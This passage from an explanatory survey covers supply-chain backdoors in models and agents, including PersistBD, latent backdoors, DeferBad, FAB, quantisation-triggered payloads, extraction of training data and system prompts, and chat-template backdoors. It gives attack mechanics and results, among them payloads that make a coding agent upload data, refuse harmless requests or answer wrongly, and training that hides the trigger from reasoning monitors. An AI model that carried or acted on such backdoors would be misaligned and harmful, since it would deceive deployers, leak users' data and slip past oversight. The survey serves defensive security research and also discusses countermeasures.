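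To test the two factors, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each on clean data. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept higher success rates. The variants didn't separate the two factors perfectly.

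PersistBD is an attack based on these results. Before release, the provider trains the backdoored model further to make the payload more certain, align the backdoor with the direction of clean training, and keep the model's behavior normal on clean inputs. The provider can't see the deployer's data, so it estimates the direction of clean training from its own clean coding sessions. The table compares PersistBD with the ordinary backdoor on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite test set.

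| Model | Backdoor | Attack success after SFT | Attack success after RL | Tasks solved at release | Tasks solved after SFT | Tasks solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| | PersistBD | 21% | 22% | 9 | 20 | 21 |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| | PersistBD | 74% | 76% | 3 | 23 | 27 |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% | 20 | 16 | 14 |
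| | PersistBD | 37% | 36% | 16 | 17 | 16 |

The improvement from 20% to 74% in the middle model is far too large to be chance, but the further rise to 76% is a difference of only two inputs. PersistBD can also work with P-Trojan's method of choosing a trigger. On an earlier split of the data, the combination kept an attack success rate of 100% after SFT.

Strength and compatibility don't explain why backdoor survival differs between models. PersistBD gave the largest model a strength of 16.1 and a compatibility of +0.024, both higher than the middle model's 14.3 and +0.016, but the largest model's backdoor survived half as often. The measures may not be comparable across models of different designs. If so, an attacker could use them to improve a particular backdoor but not to predict how much of it will survive.

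PersistBD also made the middle model's backdoor less precise at release, when the model issued the upload command on 5% of inputs without the trigger. At that rate, the chance of no upload in 100 ordinary coding steps is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. After the deployer's SFT, Zhan and colleagues found no false triggers in any of their checks during RL. A deployer would therefore be more likely to catch this backdoor by watching the delivered model's commands than by testing the finished agent.

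### The visible cost of planting a backdoor

The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of the 300 tasks, but only 20 after Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor. The deployer's training never repaired the loss. Without a clean copy for comparison, a deployer couldn't tell that the model had once been much better. But a company choosing between models would probably reject one that solved 20 tasks when others of its size solved about 100, so the largest of the three models is the least realistic candidate for adoption.

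The drop in performance may come from training on new coding sessions rather than from the backdoor itself, since such training can damage a model even when the sessions are clean. A control trained only on the clean half of the attacker's data would help separate the two effects. The two smaller models solved no tasks originally and did better after they were backdoored.

An attacker may be able to repair some of the damage before release. Syros and colleagues used a short round of RL after planting a backdoor in two newer Qwen models:

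| Model | Stage | Terminal tasks | Software bugs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| | Backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| | After RL | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| | Backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| | After RL | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

They conclude that RL recovered most or all of the lost performance. That is a fair description of the smaller model, but the larger one recovered only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded, and a customer would count those runs as failures. These losses are much smaller than the one Zhan and colleagues found, and a deployer could easily mistake them for ordinary differences between models.

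Another weakness of this backdoor was that the model acknowledged the trigger in its visible reasoning before acting, so a deployer monitoring that reasoning could notice it. When Syros and colleagues left this acknowledgement out of the poisoned training data, attack success in unfamiliar code repositories fell to 1% or less. However, other researchers have already trained models to hide such signs.

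### Other scaffolds, tasks and payloads

The attacker in Zhan and colleagues' study knows the agent's task and scaffold, but a real provider may have to guess both. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoor using sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and then ran the same models in two other scaffolds. None of these tests included a deployer training the model on clean data.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
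|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Codex expects commands in a different form, which probably explains why the attack worked less often there. Syros and colleagues also made a version that worked only when a particular Claude Code tool was available, and its success rate fell to zero without that tool. A deployer that tested this model in another scaffold would therefore not detect the backdoor, even if it used the right trigger.

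An attacker's wrong guess about the task may matter less for larger models. Before any clean training, shop agents whose poisoned examples all came from the shop had attack success rates on airline tasks of 54.6% with 3 billion parameters and 98.1% with 7 billion. But both jobs are customer service, and a backdoor planted in a shop agent might not work in a coding agent.

Zhan and colleagues also tested only one payload, and the choice of payload can make a large difference. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent directly on poisoned data, using a payload that made it visit the attacker's site instead of leaking the user's goal. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because the payload diverted it from them.

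The exact persistence figures are also uncertain because they varied with how strictly the data was divided. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhan and colleagues used a looser division, so the attacker, the deployer and the tests could share some tasks. The ordinary backdoor then survived SFT at a rate of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest model, compared with 20% and 8% under the strict division. Some overlap is plausible in practice because coding agents often train on the same public repositories. The gap between the two versions is much wider than the error from using 100 test inputs, so neither 8% nor 20% is a reliable estimate of the rate a deployer would see after its own training.

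## Backdoors completed by the deployer's own training

In the attacks described so far, the released model already contains a working backdoor, which has to survive the deployer's training. An attacker can also release a model with an incomplete backdoor that the deployer unknowingly completes by training the model. Testing the downloaded model before that training does not reveal the backdoor, even if the tester knows the trigger.

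### A trigger for a class the model lacks

Suppose an attacker wants a company's future face-recognition system to mistake strangers for a particular employee. The attacker publishes a "teacher" model that recognises celebrities. The company downloads it and retrains the last few layers on photographs of its staff to produce a "student" model. The teacher has no output for the employee, so it cannot mistake anyone for that person.

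Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, call this a latent backdoor. Before release, the attacker trains the teacher's earlier layers so that any face with the trigger, a small square in the corner of the image, produces nearly the same internal features as the employee's face. Let $h$ be the layers that the company will leave unchanged and $g$ the layers it will train. The attacker wants

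$$
h(\text{stranger with trigger}) \approx h(\text{employee})
$$

The student's output is $g(h(x))$, so whatever $g$ learns about the employee's features also applies to the stranger's. The two sets of features match only approximately, and in principle $g$ could learn to tell them apart. But the company's photographs don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't penalize $g$ for treating the two alike.

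With the backdoor that Gu and colleagues transferred to a Swedish traffic-sign network, an attacker probably couldn't choose which wrong answer the network gave. A latent backdoor allows that choice if the attacker correctly guesses a class the deployer will add.

| Teacher's task | Student's task | Attack success | Attack success with one picture of the target | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with an honest teacher |
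|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German traffic signs | American traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Celebrities' faces | 65 other public figures' faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Celebrities' faces | Irises of 520 people | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

In the main tests, the attacker had between 3 and 50 pictures of the target. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only in the face task, by 5.6 percentage points.

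These pictures came from the same collections as the student's training data, which made the attack easier. Yao and colleagues also tried pictures that a real attacker could get. When they used their own smartphone photographs of stop signs, the attack on the American student still succeeded every time. With politicians' headshots from a web search, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against a student trained on video frames. An attacker who doesn't know which politician will matter can prepare for several at once, although with nine targets in one teacher the success rate fell to 60%.

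Some released models, such as image encoders, output features rather than classes, and each deployer trains its own classifier on top. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) altered two public encoders so that images with the trigger produced features like those of a chosen class. After the deployer trained a classifier, the attack succeeded 66% to 99% of the time across three datasets.

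### Retraining the earlier layers

Yao and colleagues placed a latent backdoor in the 14th layer of a 16-layer face model. The backdoor's success rate fell to 0% when the deployer also retrained any layer before that one.

However, the provider usually recommends which layers to leave unchanged, so an attacker can write instructions that protect the backdoor. A deployer can ignore those instructions and retrain the whole model, but people reuse a teacher's layers because they have too little data to train their own well. In the face task, the student became less accurate as the deployer retrained more layers on the same data.

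*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) introduces DeferBad, an attack designed to work even if the deployer retrains any part of the model. The attack also fixes another weakness of latent backdoors, that the trigger visibly changes the teacher's internal features.

The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier. The attacker then trains some of the layers to classify triggered images correctly, while the other layers keep what they learned about the trigger. If $f$ is the released model, $g$ is the same model after clean fine-tuning and $T(x)$ is an image with the trigger, the aim is

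$$
f(T(x)) = \text{correct class}, \qquad g(T(x)) = \text{attacker's class}
$$

The released model gives correct answers only because the retrained layers compensate for the others. Fine-tuning on clean data disrupts this compensation, and the payload returns. Shin and Park report that the attack worked on two image datasets and three network designs, whichever layers the deployer retrained.

The hostile payload in the pirate-trained Llama models came back in much the same way, but in DeferBad the attacker suppresses the payload before release. The model passes every test until the deployer trains it, so a deployer that later discovers the backdoor may well suspect its own data.

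### Simulating the deployer's training

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that start to behave maliciously when someone fine-tunes them. Their attack, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), simulates the deployer's training, which RIPPLe does not, but the simulation is only a short run on general-purpose data.

The attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on clean data and measures how readily the copy produces the payload. The attacker then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will produce it more readily. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

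$$
L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{payload}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{payload}}(\theta + \varepsilon)
$$

The first term keeps the released model's answers close to those of a clean model. The second is low when the payload appears after the simulated fine-tuning, which produces the weights $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$. The third trains the model to produce the payload after a random change $\varepsilon$ to the weights, which helps the attack work when the deployer's training differs from the simulation.

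An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects the whole simulated run. FAB instead assumes that a small change to the starting weights produces the same change in the final weights. The approximation is crude, but the payload still appeared after training that ran far longer than the simulation.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested three payloads: mentioning a fast-food brand, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They trained each model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on four ordinary datasets. The table shows how often each payload appeared, with the rate for a comparable model without the attack in brackets. For the brand name, the rate in brackets was never above 0.1%.

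| Payload | Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| | Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
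| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Needless refusal | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | – |
| | Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | – |

Harmful compliance was the easiest payload to activate, probably because ordinary fine-tuning already weakens a model's safeguards. The clean 3-billion-parameter model complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before training on code and 42.7% after.

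Training on general instructions did not activate the other two payloads. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the payloads and the data, which teaches a model to answer questions normally. But the attacker's simulation also used general instructions. When they simulated training on code, mathematics or medical questions instead, the attack was always weakest against a deployer who used that same dataset. Either the conflict or the match between datasets could explain the result, and in both cases the attacker gains nothing from knowing the deployer's data.

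### Which of the deployer's choices weaken the effect

Gloaguen and colleagues varied the deployer's training for the brand-name payload in the smaller Llama model. These are averages over five runs:

| Deployer's training | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set-up | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
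| LoRA adapter only | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| One-fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Simpler optimiser (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

They describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices, which seems overstated. They tried nine alternatives to the main set-up on three datasets, and only six of the 27 results were above 10%. A low rate can still matter, though. At a rate of 3.6%, a service that sends a million replies a day would advertise the brand in 36,000 of them.

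In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, light LoRA training left a customer-service agent's backdoor fully intact. Light training may preserve a backdoor that already works but be too weak to activate a dormant one. A high learning rate weakened both FAB and the backdoors of Kurita and colleagues, but an attacker who expected it could presumably include it in the simulation.

FAB's simulation used only SFT, but the payload also appeared after DPO, at a rate of 12%, and after distillation from another model, at rates between 7% and 17%. Nobody has shown that the attack works when the deployer uses reinforcement learning on task rewards, as Cursor did.

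Li and colleagues also acknowledge that simulating fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power and that the largest model they tested had only 3 billion parameters. The attack can also make a model visibly worse. With the brand-name payload, Phi-2's score on a school science test fell from 76.3 to 66.5.

An attacker can attract deployers by making the backdoored model better at a useful task. Gloaguen and colleagues first trained a Llama model on Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and then applied FAB. The resulting model scored 48% on a Galician test, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. After a deployer fine-tuned it on medical questions, it mentioned the brand in 92.3% of its replies.

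### When the payload also needs a trigger

In most versions of FAB, the payload appears in response to ordinary requests once the deployer has fine-tuned the model. Because no user has to supply a trigger, these versions are easier to find than backdoors and are not backdoors in the strict sense, although Li and colleagues call them that.

Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version that mentions the brand only if the prompt contains a certain keyword:

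| | Before fine-tuning | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the keyword | 0.1% | 68.1% | 40.1% | 49.2% |
| Without the keyword | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

This is a true backdoor, but it only works after the deployer's clean training. Even a tester who knew the keyword would have found nothing before that training. Testers will probably miss the backdoor afterwards too, unless they know the keyword.

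### Testing the model that will be deployed

A downloaded model that passes safety tests may still become unsafe when the deployer trains it, so the deployer has to repeat the tests after training. This would be sensible even if every provider were honest, because the clean Llama models also became much more willing to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

The repeated tests have to go beyond the deployer's own task. A score on mathematics problems won't reveal that a tutor has started advertising hamburgers, but reading its replies probably will. If the payload appears in 3.6% of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 is

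$$
1 - (1 - 0.036)^{100} \approx 97\%
$$

For the keyword version after training on mathematics, the rate on ordinary requests is 0.1% and the chance is only about 10%. Testing after adaptation therefore works well against payloads that need no trigger. Against a true backdoor, its main benefit is that the backdoor is already active in the model, so a scanner designed to work without the trigger may be able to detect it.

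A deployer may also be able to expose FAB before fine-tuning the model. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a moderate amount of random noise to the weights of the smaller Llama model, it mentioned the brand in 99.1% of its replies. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, had a similar effect at 4 bits per weight, where the rate was 91.8%, but not at 8 bits, where it was 0.4%. The released model's good behaviour apparently depends on its exact weights, and small changes to them can often end it. However, Gloaguen and colleagues ran these checks on one small model with one payload, and an attacker who expected the checks might be able to train the model to pass them.

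Quantisation can activate the payload, which is also a problem for deployers because many of them quantise a model after they finish training and testing it. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) exploit quantisation and two other common conversions: pruning, which removes some weights, and merging, which combines the weights of two models. Their work comes from the same laboratory as FAB, so it isn't an independent replication, but it extends the idea of a dormant payload to models with up to 8 billion parameters.

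The researchers prepared each model to misbehave after any of 13 conversions. They tested four models with three payloads, and in 137 of the 156 combinations of model, payload and conversion, the payload appeared on at least 20% of test inputs. One payload was a backdoor that made the model answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a certain phrase. In a Llama model, the phrase had no effect before conversion but worked 95% of the time after one form of 4-bit quantisation. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning could also activate the attack.

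Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. One quantisation method uses sample text to decide how to round the weights. A brand-name payload appeared in 16% of replies with one set of sample text and in at least 82% with each of three others. The deployer therefore needs to test the exact file its service will run, and test again whenever it retrains or converts the model.

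## Theft of the deployer's training data and system prompt

The provider of a base model normally can't see the deployer's fine-tuning data or system prompt, both of which a competitor would often like to copy. A backdoor can let the provider get them. The provider releases the model, waits for a deployer to fine-tune it and put it into service, and then uses the service like any other customer.

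### Teaching a model to repeat its training queries

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, built a backdoor that steals fine-tuning data in this way. Each example in the data consists of a query and a response, and the attack recovers the queries. Queries are harder to replace than responses, because anyone who has a query can get a good response from another strong model, while well-chosen queries are expensive to collect. They may also contain customers' own words.

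Before release, the provider trains the model on a special instruction that names an opening word, such as "What". The model learns to reply with an exact copy of a training query that begins with that word, or with an apology if there is none. The provider mixes in ordinary examples to keep the model useful.

The deployer then fine-tunes the model on private data that the provider has never seen. When the provider sends the special instruction to the finished service, the model repeats queries from that data. In the tests, the provider's and the deployer's datasets had almost no queries in common.

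### Why the habit transfers to new data

The attack depends on how the deployer trains the model. For a query $x$ and a response $y$, the training loss can have two parts:

$$
L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})
$$

The first sum trains the model to predict what users write, and the second trains it to respond. Customers normally see only the second ability, because the service lets the model write only the assistant's side of the conversation. The backdoor instruction makes the model write, as the assistant, what it would expect a user to write. The instruction isn't tied to any particular query, so the stolen text changes when the deployer's training changes what the model expects users to write.

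Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing what a fine-tuned model predicts after the word "Please" when it appears in a user's message and when it appears in the model's reply to the instruction. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it. Other opening words gave the same pattern. The result fits the explanation, though it doesn't show how the network links the two sets of predictions.

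### How much the attacker recovered

The deployer's data was 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a collection of general instructions, or Finance, which also includes financial questions. To score a reply $r$, Zhang and colleagues found the training query $x$ that shared the longest opening $p$ with it and calculated

$$
\text{match ratio} = \frac{2\,|p|}{|x| + |r|}
$$

If a query and a reply are each 20 tokens long and share their first 10 tokens, the match ratio is 20/40, or 50%. The table gives the best ratio among ten replies, averaged over opening words that occurred in the data.

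| Model | Dolly, no backdoor | Dolly, backdoor | Finance, no backdoor | Finance, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

Within each family, the larger model leaked more. The backdoor hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, so a deployer would not have noticed it from that test.

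A real attacker has to guess the opening words. Zhang and colleagues tried common words from public datasets, dropped those that the model's replies suggested were absent from the training data, and collected 2,000 replies for each remaining word. In the best case, they recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word.

The share rose to 94.9% for the largest model when the attacker knew every opening word. But this attacker also knew how many queries began with each word and collected 200 replies per query, or a million in total. The extra replies may explain part of the increase.

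Guessing the opening words is fairly easy because people begin requests in similar ways. The 50,000 queries in Alpaca, a public dataset, start with only 797 different words. However, the attacker's word list came partly from Dolly, which was one of the supposedly private datasets. The 30 most common opening words in the other two public sources cover 63.6% of Dolly and 44.3% of Finance, so an attacker without Dolly's words might recover less. A version of the backdoor that uses no opening words recovered 41.3% of the Dolly queries from 15,000 replies, about as many as the usual version. But the attacker couldn't steer it towards a particular kind of query.

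Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack works on mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the provider's data. All 16 figures in that test are identical to the corresponding Finance figures, probably because of a copying error. The claim may still be right, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a match ratio of 83.0% on mathematics problems in a separate test of defences.

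A comparison by other researchers suggests that the backdoor recovers much less in some settings. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to the deployer's data but has no control over the base model. It reports that this attack outperformed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, yet in the two main results, with 50 poisoned examples, the attack recovered only 8.84% and 5.85% of the other users' questions nearly word for word. Furukawa and Oprea used specialised mathematics and coding questions and trained for three passes instead of five.

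### What the deployer can change

Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory defence among those they tried, but a test in their appendix gave a more encouraging result when they left the queries out of the training loss, which removes the first sum in the formula above. The table shows the effect of this and other choices on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Dolly.

| Deployer's choice | Best match ratio in ten replies |
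|---|---|
| Main set-up | 63.5% |
| LoRA adapter only | 63.1% |
| 8-bit quantisation after training | 66.0% |
| 1,000 safety examples added | 72.4% |
| Queries left out of the loss | 14.3% |

The last figure is lower than the 27.4% for a model without the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether leaving out the queries made the model less useful. This method also protects only the queries. The model still learns the responses, which may be confidential too, and an attacker might be able to design a backdoor that makes the model repeat them.

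Some deployers already train on queries without knowing about the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the default in TRL, a widely used training library, but the default depends on the data format. In a later version, TRL leaves the prompts out of the loss when the dataset separates them from the completions, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. For conversational data, the developer has to turn on a setting that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.

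Training for longer made the leak worse. The match ratio rose from 22.9% after one pass over the Dolly data to 82.1% after five and 86.7% after ten. This suggests that deployers could limit the leak by training for fewer passes, a defence Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. After one or two passes, the backdoored model leaked no more than the model without a backdoor did after five. A deployer that gets good results from a short training run may gain little from a longer one.

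A deployer could also ask the model to repeat its training queries and see whether it does so unusually well. This test exposed the backdoor when the provider had used a plainly worded instruction, but not when the provider had used a meaningless string. The attack recovered 35.9% of queries with the meaningless string, compared with 39.6% with the plain instruction.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example by capping its gradient and adding random noise. It reduced the match ratio on mathematics problems from 83.0% to between 3.0% and 4.2%, depending on the amount of noise. But the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, so the deployer would have lost most of the benefit of training.

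### Weights built to store training examples

An earlier attack puts the deployer's data directly into the model's weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, call the mechanism a data trap. In its simplest form, it is a single neuron with the output

$$
h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)
$$

The provider chooses the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ so that very few inputs activate the neuron. Suppose that a training example $\hat{x}$ does activate it, and let $g$ be the slope of the training loss with respect to $h$. One training step then changes the weights and the bias by

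$$
\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, \hat{x}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g
$$

The provider knows the weights it released, so it can calculate how much each weight and the bias changed. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives $\hat{x}$, the deployer's private example. If the two weights change by −0.4 and −1.4 and the bias by −2, the example was (0.2, 0.7).

Further training would normally mix this example with others. To prevent that, Feng and Tramèr make the step so large that the neuron shuts off. For any new input $x$, the step lowers the neuron's output before the cut-off at zero by $\eta\, g\,(\hat{x} \cdot x + 1)$. If $g$ is large and positive and the inputs are scaled suitably, no later input activates the neuron, so the stored example stays intact. The trap fails if the model classifies the captured example correctly, because $g$ is then negative. With $C$ classes, this happens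 about one time in $C$.

Feng and Tramèr adapted the method to BERT and to an image classifier of similar design, and recovered readable questions and recognisable pictures. The traps reduced the models' accuracy, and a trap that failed to shut could ruin the training. The reported results come from runs where this did not happen. The tests also don't cover adapters, because the deployer trained every weight.

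The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps in these two models, and a deployer that only runs an online service never releases them. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could reconstruct an input only from a small, simple network, but they could build a backdoor that reveals with certainty whether one particular example was in the training data. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) used poisoned models to make such membership tests more precise for language models and image encoders, in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*.

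Feng and Tramèr's work also qualifies the results on differential privacy. Developers often add little noise because they assume real attacks are much weaker than the theoretical worst case. Malicious weights can bring an attack close to that worst case. Although a small amount of noise stopped Zhang and colleagues' extraction, it may not protect the deployer against weights designed for a different attack.

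Secrets such as passwords and API keys are harder to extract with Zhang and colleagues' method, because they are random strings that may appear only once. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack in the program code that comes with some models instead of in the weights. When the deployer trains the model, the code looks for secrets and makes the model memorise them. This attack recovered over 98% of the artificial secrets in the main tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none. Leaving queries out of the loss probably wouldn't help, since the malicious code adds a loss of its own. A deployer can avoid the attack by refusing to run the provider's code, but nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require that code.

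| Attack | What the provider alters | Access needed after fine-tuning | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, data traps in BERT and the image classifier | Weights | The fine-tuned weights | Individual training examples |
| Feng and Tramèr, membership test | Weights | Queries with numerical scores, and the example in question | Whether the example was in the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Text replies | Training queries |
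| Li and colleagues | Model code | Text replies | Passwords, keys and similar secrets |

### MetaBackdoor: a system prompt revealed by a long message

A system prompt is in one respect easier to steal than training data, because the model receives it with every request and doesn't have to memorise it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to reveal the system prompt when the input reached a certain length. The trigger contains no special words. Language models need information about the position of each token to understand word order, and the backdoor uses this information to detect a long input.

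The poisoned training examples used ten common system prompts, but the model also revealed prompts that weren't in those examples. With an input-length threshold of 64 tokens, it revealed the prompt on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, 75% of those with 65 and all of those with 67. It could often reproduce system prompts made of random characters too, so it must have been copying the current prompt rather than one memorized in training.

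Wen and colleagues assume that an outsider has poisoned the training data, but a malicious provider could plant the same backdoor. They tested whether it would survive a deployer's training by planting it with a coding dataset and then fine-tuning the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor.

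A success rate of 40% is enough for theft, because the provider needs the system prompt only once. Five independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. But the 40% comes from a single test with one unrelated task. A news-sorting service could also easily block the leak by rejecting any reply that isn't a topic label.

A user can trigger this backdoor by accident. Sixty-four tokens is about 50 English words, so if the threshold applied to users' messages, anyone who wrote a full paragraph could receive the system prompt, and the deployer would soon find out. An attacker could require an exact length instead, but if messages were spread evenly between 1 and 500 tokens, a service with a million messages a day would still get about 2,000 of that length. Wen and colleagues also combined the length with a special word, which makes accidents much rarer but puts a suspicious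 string back into the input.

In another version of the attack, the attacker intends the user to trigger the backdoor by accident. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker once the conversation is long enough. The model did this correctly in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens, 37% with 500 to 700, and 75% with more than 700. They counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, and only 32 trials were in the longest group. The user can lose private information just by continuing to talk, but only if the service lets the model send emails without approval.

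### Checking replies for stolen text

Unlike with most backdoors, the deployer knows what the payload will look like, because the stolen text is its own. It could compare each reply with its system prompt and training queries and block close matches. Zhang and colleagues suggest research on this kind of filter but don't test one. An attacker could respond by training the model to disguise the text. In Li and colleagues' tests, a general safety filter let through 23% of the stolen secrets when they were in plain text and 94% after simple encoding.

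The extraction attack also produces a lot of traffic, because collecting 2,000 replies for each of fifty opening words means up to 100,000 replies to nearly identical requests. Limits on each account would slow the attacker, though 15,000 replies were enough to recover about 2,000 queries from Dolly. MetaBackdoor needs only a few long messages, so the deployer would have to notice the leak in the replies.

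### The provider's incentives

A provider that steals data needs no accomplice and keeps everything it takes, unlike the seller of a SHIP trigger. The same backdoor may also work on many services, each with different data.

The provider first has to find services that use its model. Deployers often name their base model. For cases where they don't, Zhang and colleagues added a second backdoor, in which a meaningless string triggers a fixed reply that identifies the model. After the deployer's training, this backdoor worked in 99% of attempts with a Qwen model and 81% with a Llama model.

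The provider also needs access to the service. A company that uses its model only internally is much less exposed to theft by query, even though its data may be more valuable than a public chatbot's. The company would become vulnerable if it later opened the service to customers or, for data traps, published the fine-tuned weights.

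## Altered files and suspect models in circulation

A deployer may know which laboratory trained its base model but have downloaded the file from someone else. Laboratories usually release a model at full precision, which takes a lot of memory to run. Other people then quantise it, merge it with other models, package it for particular software and upload the result under their own names. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the main format for quantised models, in April 2026.

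Each of these people is a provider to whoever downloads the file next, and each could plant a backdoor. An honest provider can also pass on a backdoor without knowing it, or activate a dormant one by quantising the model, as the experiments in *All-in-One* showed. The laboratory's cryptographic hash can't distinguish an honest quantised copy from a tampered one, because quantisation changes the stored weights and neither copy matches the original. According to Fogel and colleagues, GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of who built them, and people treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

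### A backdoor in the chat template

An intermediary can add a backdoor by editing a model's chat template, without changing the weights. A language model reads one continuous sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish between speakers. The chat template is a small program that assembles this sequence from the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and marks where each part begins. A GGUF file stores the template as text next to the weights, and the software that runs the model executes it before every reply.

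Most templates use a language called Jinja2, which allows conditions. The attacker adds a few lines that check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, insert a hidden instruction ahead of the deployer's system prompt. Let $T$ be the original template, $m$ the conversation, $\tau$ the trigger and $\pi$ the hidden instruction. The altered template produces

$$
T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
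$$

The model then follows the instructions in that position, as it was trained to do. The attacker needs no training data and almost no computing power, only a text editor and an account on a model-sharing site.

This backdoor is also more precise than one in the weights. SHIP had to train its models not to respond to near-misses, whereas a template compares strings exactly. Without the phrase, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who opens the template can read the trigger and the payload.

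### Results across models and software

Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Neither the phrase with a clean template nor the altered template without the phrase made much difference. These are some of the individual results, each from 500 questions:

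| Model | Accuracy with the original template and no trigger | Accuracy with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
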